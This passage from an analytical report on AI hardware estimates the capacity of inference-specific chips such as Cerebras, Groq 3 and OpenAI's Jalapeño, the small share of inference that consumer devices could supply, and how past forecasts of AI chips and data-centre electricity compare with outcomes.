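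Cerebras makes each chip from almost an entire wafer. Its current chip, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of on-chip memory, so holding the 500 GB model takes 12 chips, or 22 with the data for 100 long sessions. Six B200s could hold the same model and session data, and one wafer yields about 21 B200s, so Cerebras uses about 75 times as many wafers for the same number of sessions.

Cerebras's chips are much faster than B200s, which narrows the gap. Cerebras (2026) says it runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second. Six B200s serving 100 long sessions at once could generate at most about 50 tokens per second for each session. If Cerebras could run the 500 GB model at 750 tokens per second, it would use about five times as many wafers per token as the B200s.

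Cerebras is growing quickly from a small base. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $231 million, up 70% in a year, and orders worth $26 billion, many of them from OpenAI. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 MW of Cerebras capacity, which the companies will build in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). OpenAI can add another 1.25 GW through 2030, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on Cerebras' stock-market filing.

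Cerebras had about 600 MW of data centre capacity running or under contract for the end of 2027. All the chips that designers will have sold by the end of 2026, a year earlier, need about 43 GW, or about 70 times as much. Cerebras is also pairing its chips with GPUs, and says that splitting the work this way raises throughput up to fivefold. It planned to start using a system built with AMD in the last quarter of 2026.

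### Chips built for prefill

A prefill chip needs little memory bandwidth, so it can use cheaper memory than HBM. Nvidia announced the best-known example, Rubin CPX, in September 2025. It was to have 128 GB of GDDR7, which is used in gaming graphics cards and needs no stacking or CoWoS packaging.

3DTested reported in March 2026 that Groq 3 had replaced one of Nvidia's own chips. That chip was almost certainly CPX, which is missing from the racks Nvidia now lists for the Rubin platform.

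Agents have weakened the case for chips that specialize in processing prompts. Epoch AI assumes about 25 prompt tokens for each generated one. If a server can reuse 95% of them from its cache, as SemiAnalysis found for coding agents, it has to process only about 1.25 new prompt tokens for each token it generates.

A fixed split between prefill and decode chips also wastes hardware whenever traffic changes, which is Shan and colleagues' main objection. Suppose an operator buys 50 prefill chips and 50 decode chips, and agents then shift the work to 30% prefill and 70% decode. The decode chips are fully busy when the system is doing 71 chips' worth of work, leaving 29 prefill chips idle.

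Operators can get much of the benefit without special hardware by assigning some identical GPUs to prefill and the rest to decode, then changing the split as traffic changes. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that Nvidia GPUs divided this way beat undivided ones at almost all speeds when serving the model DeepSeek R1. AMD's chips gained only at low speeds, probably because their software was less mature. OpenAI decided not to divide its Jalapeño chips between prefill and decode.

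### Custom chips from cloud companies and OpenAI

Google has built chips for inference since at least 2020, when it introduced the inference-only TPU v4i. Its later v5e and v6e were also cheap chips aimed mainly at inference. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $4,100 for a v6e, against $12,000 for the larger TPUv7, which also trains models. TPU shipments now total about 2 million H100e a quarter, but Google does not publish how many serve customers.

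Amazon began with a separate inference chip, Inferentia, but now mostly buys Trainium, which handles both training and inference. By February 2026 it had received more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that 200,000 to 1 million Inferentia and first-generation Trainium chips shipped in 2024, each with roughly 30% of a Trainium2's computing power.

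Microsoft and Meta are further behind. Microsoft announced an inference chip, Maia 200, in January 2026, and Meta uses its MTIA chips largely to choose which adverts and posts to show users. Shan and colleagues say neither programme has succeeded yet, despite years of work. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, roughly a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates Google spent on TPUs.

OpenAI designed its Jalapeño inference chip with Broadcom and announced it in June 2026. It plans to install such chips at gigawatt scale over several generations (OpenAI, 2026). The team took about 16 months from hiring its first engineers to finishing the design. But in late August OpenAI had only engineering samples, and most of the 2027 production is due at the end of that year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have a limited number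 of systems installed in 2026 and still depends on Nvidia and others for training.

OpenAI's next goal is 100 MW of Jalapeño chips. A system of 128 chips needs about 160 kW, or 1,250 W per chip, so 100 MW would run about 80,000 chips. If Jalapeño's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, each chip is equivalent to about 3.4 H100e, for a total of about 270,000 H100e. That is less than 0.5% of the 60 million H100e that chip designers would sell in 2027 if sales doubled.

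### Which shortages the chips avoid

| Design | HBM | CoWoS packaging | Wafers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 | Not needed | Not needed | Samsung 4 nm | In production, volume unpublished |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Not needed | Not needed | TSMC 5 nm, many per model | About $0.9 billion of sales in 2026 |
| Rubin CPX (prefill) | Replaced by GDDR7 | Not needed | TSMC 3 nm | Apparently dropped |
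| TPU, Trainium | Needed | Needed | TSMC | Millions of chips in use |
| Jalapeño | Needed | Needed | TSMC 3 nm | Samples, volume from 2027 |

All inference-specific chips need electricity and data centres. GDDR7, like HBM, comes from the DRAM makers' factories, so a prefill chip that uses it would ease the HBM shortage but still be partly limited by it.

Custom chips with HBM mostly change who designs the chips. Jalapeño's memory bandwidth of 15.4 TB/s suggests that it uses six HBM4 stacks, at about 2.56 TB/s each. Rubin uses eight. With 24 stacks, a company could therefore build four Jalapeños, with 62 TB/s of total memory bandwidth, or three Rubins, with 66 TB/s. When HBM supply is the limit, building Jalapeños instead of Rubins adds no decode capacity.

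The answer changes when power is the limit, because the four Jalapeños are rated at 2,800 W and the three Rubins at 5,400 to 6,900 W. The power for those three Rubins could run about twice as many Jalapeños. Shan and colleagues say data centre power is OpenAI's limit, and OpenAI argues that chips should be measured by output per unit of power.

Chips that use on-chip memory instead of HBM can add hardware even when HBM is scarce. In the earlier middle estimates for 2030, there are enough wafers for 570 million H100e but enough HBM for only 270 million, which leaves about 2 million wafers unused. If all of these became Cerebras chips, they would hold 0.09 EB of memory, less than 1% of the 9.8 EB of HBM made that year. They would add a great deal of speed but almost no memory for more long sessions.

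### Makers' claims and independent tests

Groq 3's headline result is 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context, which Nvidia calls four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured this speed, but StorageReview notes that it used a private system Nvidia supplied before release, while the rivals' figures came from live services with paying customers. Gemma also has only 31 billion parameters and fits in one rack, so the result is weak evidence of how fast Groq 3 would run a trillion-parameter model spread over four.

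OpenAI's results for Jalapeño are better supported but incomplete. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, where the chip produced more tokens per megawatt than every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip in the comparison. It also beat early Rubin results, even though Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, and Jalapeño did not. Jalapeño and Rubin produced about the same number of tokens per dollar.

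But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the tests used single requests with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of reply. SemiAnalysis has its own test of long agent sessions, where managing caches matters most, but had not yet seen Jalapeño run it. Better software could improve the results and long sessions could worsen them, so Jalapeño's advantage for agents remains unproven.

The speed chosen for a comparison can affect the result more than the hardware does. Nvidia says that Rubin produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens per second, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result. When SemiAnalysis compared Rubin with the older GB200, using results Nvidia published with the cloud company CoreWeave, it found a 5.4-fold increase.

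A new system's advantage over an older one is larger at speeds the older one can barely reach. The advantage can also shrink as speed rises. Patel and colleagues found that each rack-mounted GB200 produced almost three times as much as a B200 in an ordinary server at 60 tokens per second per user, but barely more at 130. Nvidia's claims are not always inflated. It said in 2024 that Blackwell would serve models up to 30 times as fast as the H100, and Patel and colleagues later measured up to 55 times, at 75 tokens per second.

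No independent test in these sources compares the on-chip designs with GPUs on tokens per megawatt. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI in its benchmark, but not Groq 3, Cerebras or Trainium. Artificial Analysis has a newer test that measures agents per megawatt, which would be a better way to evaluate these chips than a speed record for a single session.

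### Do fleet estimates count them?

The 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 already include TPUs, Trainium and Inferentia, but not chips from Cerebras, Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI. The omitted chips add little capacity for now. Cerebras' 2026 revenue of about $885 million would buy GB300s equivalent to about 50,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the H100e sold that year.

Groq 3 could distort Epoch AI's chip count even if it isn't listed there. Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from revenue, and in the past it has counted minor Nvidia products as the main models. If it did the same with Groq 3, every $1 billion of Groq sales would add about 23,000 nonexistent GB300s to the count. Jalapeño raises a similar problem because Epoch AI estimates TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue. Starting in 2027, it will have to subtract OpenAI's orders from that revenue or it will count them as Google's.

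H100e is also a poor unit for these chips because it counts operations per second and ignores memory speed. A Groq 3 rack does about 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 160 H100e. That is little more than a quarter of the figure for a rack of 72 Rubins, but the Groq rack reads its memory about 25 times as fast.

### How much of serving they could do by 2030

The estimate below leaves out TPUs and Trainium because they also train models and the fleet totals already include them. It uses power because that is the one measure that covers all the designs. The IEA's projection implies that AI data centres will draw about 66 GW on average in 2030, which would require about 94 GW of capacity if they run at 70% of peak. If half of that capacity serves customers, about 47 GW will be used for serving.

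| Capacity in 2030 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | 3 GW |
| Groq 3, its successors and similar chips | 0.5 GW | 4 GW |
| OpenAI's own chips | 1.5 GW | 8 GW |
| Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and others | 0.5 GW | 4 GW |
| Total | 3.25 GW | 19 GW |
| Share of serving capacity | 7% | 40% |

Only the Cerebras row is based on signed contracts. Its low figure is OpenAI's current order, and its high figure adds OpenAI's full option and 1 GW for other customers. The high figure for OpenAI's own chips assumes it builds most of the 10 GW that it and Broadcom announced in October 2025. The other figures are guesses. Anthropic, for example, confirmed only in August 2026 that it wants to build its own chip. The share is more likely to be below 20% than above it, because new chip programmes usually slip and first versions are rarely competitive.

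Inference-specific chips would raise total output by much less than their share of serving capacity. If power is the limit, and these chips supply 20% of serving capacity and produce 1.5 times as many tokens per watt as the GPUs they replace, world token output would rise by 10%. If HBM is the limit, the number of long sessions would barely change.

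## How much inference could phones, PCs and other consumer devices supply?

Consumer devices could realistically add about 0.5% to 2% to data centres' capacity to run small models, and almost nothing to their capacity to run models near the frontier. The world's phones and PCs hold far more memory than its AI data centres, but very little of that memory can add to inference capacity.

### How much hardware people own

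TechInsights' *Narrative* forecast that 4.7 billion smartphones would be in use in 2025. The research firm Counterpoint found that the number grew by only 2% that year and that owners now keep a new phone for nearly four years (MacTech, 2026). Microsoft counted 1.6 billion PCs running Windows each month in spring 2026 (Windows Latest, 2026).

Counts of gaming hardware are less reliable. The table uses assumed totals of 120 million current consoles, mostly PlayStation 5s, and 200 million gaming graphics cards. An older estimate by the research project AI Impacts put the combined speed of all the world's GPUs at 1.4 to 7.7 sextillion 32-bit operations per second. At 12 trillion per card, that equals 120 million to 640 million gaming cards, so 200 million is plausible.

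The figures per device are rough assumptions for the average device in use, which is several years old.

| | Number in use | Memory | Bandwidth | Advertised 8-bit operations per second | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 4.7 billion | 6 GB | 35 GB/s | 10 trillion | 24 million H100e |
| PCs | 1.6 billion | 12 GB | 50 GB/s | 5 trillion | 4 million H100e |
| Gaming cards | 200 million | 8 GB | 250 GB/s | 100 trillion | 10 million H100e |
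| Consoles | 120 million | 16 GB | 400 GB/s | 20 trillion | 1 million H100e |
| Total | | | | | 39 million H100e |

The total equals more than three-quarters of the roughly 50 million H100e that chip designers will have sold by the end of 2026. If every phone matched Samsung's Galaxy S24 Ultra, which is rated at 45 trillion operations per second, phones alone would add up to 106 million H100e.

### Which models fit

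The sizes below assume half a byte per parameter. The operating system, other apps and the KV cache need several gigabytes more.

| Device | Example of a model that fits | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Phone with 8–12 GB | Google's Gemma 4 E4B, about 4 billion parameters | 2 GB |
| Laptop with 16 GB | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, 22 billion | 11 GB |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 card, 32 GB | Google's Gemma 4 31B, 31 billion | 16 GB |

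In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. A 31-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, about the same as OpenAI's o1 (52) from December 2024. GPT-5 scored 69 a few days after the Qwen3 model came out. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

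Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings up to October 2026, does not update that measurement, but it covers open models of any size. These trailed the best closed models by about four months in early 2026, and by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. The strongest open models are far too big for a gaming card, so models that fit on a single card probably lag by more than four months.

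Phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz says that Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 23 months earlier. His comparison relies on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, so it is weak evidence of how the model performs on long tasks.

### From advertised speed to usable speed

Memory limits decoding speed on small devices as it does in data centres, so advertised arithmetic speeds are a poor guide to how fast a device generates text. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested a small accelerator rated at 40 trillion operations per second on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model needs about 3 billion operations per token, so the rated speed implies about 13,000 tokens per second, but the accelerator produced only 6.9.

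Bandwidth is therefore a better starting point. Consumer devices have about 340 million TB/s in total. This is roughly twice the 175 million TB/s of the AI chips sold by the end of 2026, assuming those chips still have about 3.5 TB/s per H100e. Several corrections reduce the consumer total.

A phone with 4 GB of memory cannot hold a useful model. The calculation below assumes that 35% of phones, half of PCs and 70% of gaming cards can hold a model with 4 billion parameters.

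Software limits how much inference consumer devices can supply. Console makers allow only approved programs, and phone operating systems restrict what apps can do in the background. Speed also depends heavily on the software framework. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) reports tests of phones' neural processing units (NPUs), the circuits behind most advertised AI speeds. On the same phone with the same model, the NPU processed prompts at 115 to 1,464 tokens per second, depending on the framework. It wrote replies at 23 tokens per second, while the phone's ordinary processor, using a different framework, reached 56.

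**Heat and battery.** When Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the same prompt 20 times in a row, an iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its top speed within three runs, and an S24 Ultra lost about 15% over all 20. Heavy use also wears out batteries. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) assumes that the Pixel 8's battery, which holds about 18 watt-hours, lasts 1,000 charge cycles. Drawing 5 watts from it for eight hours a night would use up those cycles in about 15 months. A phone that ran directly from the charger would avoid most of this wear.

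The calculation assumes each device is idle, switched on and plugged in for eight hours a day. This is generous, since a phone used only for its owner's questions would run a model for minutes a day.

A phone serving one user has to read all 2 GB of weights for each token it writes, plus the session's cache. If the cache takes 280 MB, as it does for 8,000 tokens on Kimi K2.6, the phone reads about 2.3 GB per token. A server that batches a hundred sessions shares each read of the weights among them and reads about 0.3 GB per token, so it gets nearly eight times as many tokens from the same memory bandwidth.

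Energy measurements also show how much batching matters. Guégain and Coignion ran 18 versions of small models on two phones and a server with an Nvidia A100. The phones used about three times as much energy per token as the server did when it handled 100 prompts at once. When the server handled one prompt at a time, it used 5.4 times as much energy per token as it did with batches, which was more than the phones used.

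| Usable bandwidth for a small model, million TB/s | Phones | PCs | Gaming cards | Consoles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All devices in use | 165 | 80 | 50 | 48 | 343 |
| Enough memory | 58 | 40 | 35 | 48 | 181 |
| Software can use it | 29 | 30 | 28 | 0 | 87 |
| Speed they can sustain | 20 | 24 | 28 | 0 | 72 |
| Eight hours a day | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 24 |
| One session at a time | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 3 |

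If a quarter of the AI chips sold are still waiting to be installed, data centres have about 130 million TB/s running, so consumer devices could add about 2%. Gaming cards could do better by serving many users at once. An 8 GB card has room for the model and about 18 short sessions, which would make it nearly as efficient as a server. Slow home connections would hardly matter, because the whole model fits on the card and only text is sent over the network. Using gaming cards this way would raise the consumer total to about 9 million TB/s, or 7% of what data centres have running.

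*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) is much more optimistic. It calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model can write 10 to 11 tokens per second on Apple's M4 Max laptop chip and about 90 on an H100, and concludes that consumer hardware could handle 70% to 80% of companies' AI work. But the H100 figure is for a single session, and an operator would run many at once. Also, few people own a laptop with an M4 Max.

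### Why homes can't share one large model

Most homes have no device that can hold a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 500 GB. Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory in 2025, but it cost about $9,500. The alternative is to split the model's layers among many machines, each of which runs its layers and passes the results to the next. Volunteers could do this only with open models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their best models.

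The machines have to pass results from one to the next for every token, so network delays add up. If 50 gaming cards with 24 GB each hold the model and its caches, and each transfer between homes takes 30 milliseconds, every token takes 1.5 seconds. An agent would then write about 40 tokens a minute, even if the cards did their arithmetic instantly.

Long prompts cause longer delays. In a model of this size, the intermediate result for one token is about 7,000 numbers, or 14 KB. A 128,000-token prompt produces 1.8 GB of these results, which would take 12 minutes to upload from the first home at 20 megabits per second. Computers in the chain may also go offline. If each has a 2% chance of doing so in any hour, at least one of the 50 will drop out in 64% of hours, and the others must then replace its part of the cache.

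Splitting a model between computers can slow it down even inside one building. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a test in which two laptops on the same Wi-Fi network shared a model with 8 billion parameters. Together they generated 16 tokens per second, compared with 25 for one laptop alone. Splitting added 20 milliseconds per token, about 6 from the network and 14 from software. Serving two users at once and checking several drafted tokens per network trip raised the total to 44 tokens per second, so splitting can be worthwhile when several people share the machines.

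Petals, the best-known project to try this over the internet, pooled volunteers' GPUs to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Its developers reported about one token per second, which is very slow but still much faster than running the model on a single GPU that had to fetch the weights from ordinary memory or a disk. A newer system, *Parallax* (2025), produced 1.6 times as much output on average as earlier decentralised systems, and 3.6 times at best.

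### What Folding@home achieved in 2020

Folding@home shows how much computing volunteers can supply when the work suits their computers. The project simulates how proteins move. Each volunteer's computer downloads a piece of the work, calculates for hours and sends back the result. The computers don't need to exchange data with each other, so slow connections do little harm.

When Folding@home turned to the COVID-19 virus in early 2020, hundreds of thousands of people joined. Its scientists estimated that it peaked at about one exaFLOP (a billion billion operations) per second, using 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. It was faster than any supercomputer of the time, but about 15,000 H100s could match it in the same 32-bit arithmetic. By October 2025, Colossus 2 alone had the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s.

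If there were also 200 million gaming cards then, only about one in 700 took part, even though a global emergency gave people an unusually strong reason to help. Participation fell afterwards. Payment might attract more owners, but the sums are small. A typical gaming card has about a twentieth of an H100's arithmetic speed, so if an H100 earns $2 an hour, the card would earn about 80 cents in eight hours. Electricity for those eight hours would cost roughly 27 cents in the United States.

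### The memory shortage holds devices back

AI data centres are also making it harder for consumer devices to improve. The HBM they use takes factory space from ordinary memory, and phone makers' memory costs have risen about 350% in a year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In February, IDC (2026) expected some phones to come with 8 GB of memory instead of 12 GB at the same price, and expected similar cuts in PCs.

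TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) projected that the average memory in a new phone would rise 10% to 8.5 GB in 2026. This is partly because makers are producing fewer of the cheapest phones, which have the least memory. Within each price range, memory is flat or falling, with 12 GB now the norm for expensive phones, 8 GB for mid-range ones and about 4 GB for the cheapest. TrendForce also expects phone makers to rely more on cloud services, which would move inference from phones into data centres.

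People are replacing their devices more slowly too. IDC forecasts that phone shipments will fall to 953 million in 2027, a quarter below 2025, and PC shipments to 227 million, the fewest since 2005 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects no relief from the shortage until the second half of 2028, so most phones and PCs in use that year will have been designed before the shortage ended.

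### Usable capacity as a share of data centres

The share depends mostly on how many owners take part. For small models, the table uses the 2% to 7% calculated above.

The estimate for large models assumes that 5 million people own cards with at least 24 GB. They could form 100,000 groups of 50, each running about 155 long sessions at once, with each session producing one token every 1.5 seconds. If the groups ran eight hours a day, together they would average about 3.4 million tokens per second. Data centres could produce about 2.2 billion tokens per second if the whole running fleet matched Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell chips with long prompts.

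| Owners of suitable devices who take part | Small models (about 4 billion parameters) | Large open models (about 1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2–7% | 0.2% |
| One in four | 0.5–2% | 0.04% |
| One in 700, as with Folding@home | 0.003–0.01% | Under 0.001% |

One in four is a reasonable guess for the participation rate with small models, because phone and PC makers can build them into the operating system and owners don't have to volunteer. The rate for large models is effectively zero, because they would need volunteers with expensive graphics cards, and few people would want output at less than one token per second.

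Both shares will probably shrink by 2030. If data centres' bandwidth doubles every year while that of consumer devices grows 10% a year, the consumer share will fall about elevenfold in four years. The Futurum Group, an analyst firm, is more optimistic, projecting that 86 million home machines running AI for eight hours a day could replace 56 TWh of data-centre electricity use a year. Each machine would have to replace about 220 watts of data-centre load while running, or roughly a quarter of an H100e at the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200. The average gaming card has a fifth of that speed, so the projection depends on tens of millions of households buying much better hardware during a memory shortage.

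## How accurate have past forecasts of chips and data centres been?

Since 2023, most forecasts of AI chips and spending on them have been too low, some by a factor of two within three years. Before the AI boom, forecasts of data centres' electricity use were usually too high. The amount of AI hardware four years after a forecast could be anywhere from a third to three times what was predicted, though this range is based on very few cases.

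The table covers forecasts made before 2026. Two of the main ones are Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024) and Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which provided the hardware estimates for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The oldest come from Peter Huber and Mark Mills, who wrote about energy for *Forbes*, and from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Where a forecast's target year is still in the future, the table shows what its growth rate implied for a year that has already arrived.

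| Made in | By | Quantity | Predicted | Outcome so far | Outcome ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Huber and Mills | Digital economy's share of US electricity, about 2009 | 50% | A few per cent | About 0.1 |
| 2007 | EPA | US data centres' electricity, 2011 | 107 TWh | 70–80 TWh | 0.7 |
| June 2023 | AMD | World sales of AI accelerators, 2025 | $67 billion | Over $150 billion | Over 2.2 |
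| July 2023 | TSMC | AI share of its revenue, 2028 | Low teens | High teens in 2025 | Passed in 2024 |
| Dec 2023 | AMD | World sales of AI accelerators, 2025 | $134 billion | Over $150 billion | Over 1.1 |
| Jan 2024 | IEA | World data centres' electricity, 2026 | 640 TWh | About 560 TWh | 0.9 |
| Early 2024 | Wall Street analysts | Growth in cloud companies' capital spending, 2024 | 20% | Over 50% | Over 1.25 |
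| Aug 2024 | Epoch AI | Yearly growth in H100e sold | 1.8–2.7 times | 2.5 times | In range |
| Aug 2024 | Epoch AI | US AI data centre power, end of 2025 | 6.5 GW | About 11 GW | 1.7 |
| Early 2025 | Wall Street analysts | Growth in cloud companies' capital spending, 2025 | 20% | Over 50% | Over 1.25 |
| April 2025 | IEA | World data centres' electricity, 2025 | 476 TWh | 485 TWh | 1.0 |
| April 2025 | Dean | World fleet, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million | 1.1 |
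| April 2025 | Dean | World fleet, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 50 million | 1.25 |
| April 2025 | Dean | AI data centre power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | 25–30 GW | 1.7–2 |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | Largest AI data centre, November 2026 | 1 million H100e | 1.5 million | 1.5 |

### The AI 2027 fleet forecast

Dean expected the fleet to grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean's figures need little conversion to compare with Epoch AI's. Dean multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, but both rate a B200 at about 2.5 H100e. Dean leaves out chips less than a quarter as fast as an H100, such as the H20 and Google's TPU v5e, which make up about 5% of Epoch AI's total.

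The prediction for 2025 was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean put the fleet at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 6.9 million. Dean expected the fleet to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it nearly tripled. Starting from 6.9 million, Dean's growth rate would have given 14.6 million, more than a quarter below the outcome.

The 2027 figure looks reachable. If the fleet stands at 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, companies would need to sell 50 million in 2027, up from about 30 million in 2026. That requires sales to grow by two-thirds, whereas they have recently grown 2.5-fold a year.

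The totals used to check these forecasts are also estimates. Epoch AI's figures add up to about 16.5 million H100e by September 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia at 2.96 million in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total, which implies 4.5 million for all makers that quarter and a cumulative 21 million by the end of the year. Estimates for mid-2026 differ more. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks held about 12 million H100e, or 27% of deployed computing power, which implies 44 million in total. Estimates based on chip sales are 31 to 33 million. The 12 million may include capacity still under construction. If 44 million is right, the fleet passed Dean's figure for the end of 2026 five months early.

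Dean's split of the fleet between companies was less accurate than the total, though the estimate for the leading AI company was very close. Dean forecast that this company would have 9% of 18 million H100e around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million. Dean's figures imply about 4 million for Google, which had about 5 million according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. They also imply 1.5 million for xAI, whose two Colossus sites had roughly 0.6 million in autumn 2025.

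The power forecast was much worse than the chip forecast. Dean assumed that an H100 in a data centre draws about 1,000 watts and a B200 about 1,700, which is 25% to 45% less than Epoch AI's server figures imply once cooling is included. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, which it gets by multiplying their rated power by 2.5 to cover overhead. That multiplier is probably a little high for newer chips. The method used earlier for the end of 2026 gives 25 GW. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 29.6 GW, but this is so close to Epoch AI's number that it probably isn't independent.

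### Epoch AI's 2024 report

Epoch AI expected chip makers to produce 30% to 100% more GPU dies each year until 2030. That forecast doesn't include improvements in the dies themselves. Dean cites an Epoch AI trend of 35% more speed per unit of chip area each year, and including it raises the forecast to growth of 1.8 to 2.7 times a year in H100 equivalents (H100e). Actual growth was 2.5 times a year, near the top of that range.

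The report's best-known figure is that one developer could devote 100 million H100e to a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Epoch AI assumed that this developer would hold 10% to 40% of the world's chips and use about 80% of them for training. If it held a quarter, the run would use a fifth of the world's chips, which implies a world total of about 500 million H100e. Reaching that total from 50 million at the end of 2026 would take growth of 78% a year for four years.

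The shorter-range figures quoted in the report were too low. It cited projections that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, but Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.7 million H100s and H200s. It also reported that TSMC planned to increase packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would have raised CoWoS capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 59,000 at the end of 2026. TrendForce expects about 130,000 by then.

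The report's power forecast was its least accurate. It started from 3 GW of AI capacity in North America at the end of 2023 and projected about 30 GW in the United States by 2030. By the end of 2025, the chips sold worldwide needed about 19 GW of IT power. If 72% of those chips were in the United States and a fifth of them were not yet installed, US sites had about 11 GW, compared with 6.5 GW on the projected path. The same calculation gives about 25 GW for the end of 2026, so the United States will probably pass the 2030 figure in 2027.

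Both forecasts also did poorly at predicting which input would run short. Epoch AI expected power to limit training first and didn't expect wafers to be the main limit on chips. Dean called wafers "very unlikely" to hold back AI chips over the next three years. Less than two years later, 3 nm wafers and HBM are probably the scarcest inputs.

### What chip makers and analysts expected

In June 2023, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the market for data centre AI accelerators would grow from $30 billion that year to $150 billion in 2027. In December 2023 she raised the 2023 figure to $45 billion and the 2027 figure to $400 billion, and in October 2024 she forecast $500 billion for 2028. For comparison, Nvidia alone had revenue of $111 billion from AI computing products in the nine months to October 2025.

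TSMC said in July 2023 that AI processors brought in about 6% of its revenue and that their share would reach the low teens in five years. The share reached the mid-teens in 2024. TSMC had changed its definition of AI processors by then, adding some memory controllers and dropping general-purpose processors, but that can't explain why the share reached the forecast level four years early.

Forecasts one quarter ahead are much more accurate. In May 2023 Nvidia told investors to expect revenue of $11 billion, and it took in $13.5 billion, 23% more. For the quarter that ended in October 2025, it forecast $54 billion and took in $57 billion, about 6% more. Its May 2022 forecast of $8.1 billion was too high. Revenue was $6.7 billion because demand for gaming cards collapsed within weeks.

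At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected the big cloud companies' capital spending to rise by about 20% that year, but it rose by more than 50% each time, according to Goldman Sachs. The companies' own plans were closer but still too low. For 2025, Dean lists plans of $75 billion at Google, $100 billion at Amazon and $65 billion at Meta. They spent about $91 billion, $131 billion and $72 billion, or 23% more in total than planned.

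Most of these forecasters started from existing orders and budgets. A company's annual plan covers projects its board has approved, analysts build their figures on those plans, and TSMC adds up customers' requests and then discounts the total. During a boom, customers keep adding orders after the forecast comes out. Dean did better by assuming that packaging and HBM makers would beat their own plans and double capacity every year, then lowering that to 1.65 times because newer chips are harder to make. CoWoS capacity grew by a factor of about 1.9 in both 2025 and 2026.

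Extending recent growth would have produced a worse forecast. Sales rose from about 1.3 million H100e in 2023 to 5.3 million in 2024. If they had instead grown sixfold each year from 2023, the pace Epoch AI estimates for that year, they would have reached about 280 million in 2026, nine times the likely figure.

### Electricity forecasts

Huber and Mills claimed in 1999 that computers already used 13% of US electricity, including about 8% for the internet, and that the digital economy would use half within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all office, telecoms and network equipment used about 3%. Huber and Mills had assumed that a PC and its accessories drew several times more power than measurements showed, and multiplied that by a fast-growing number of users.

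The EPA's estimate was far more careful. It reported to Congress in 2007 that US data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and would use 107 TWh in 2011 if trends continued. In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey estimated that they had used between 67 and 86 TWh in 2010, compared with about 96 TWh on the EPA's projected trend. The recession had cut server sales, and companies had learned to do more work with fewer computers by running many virtual servers on one machine.

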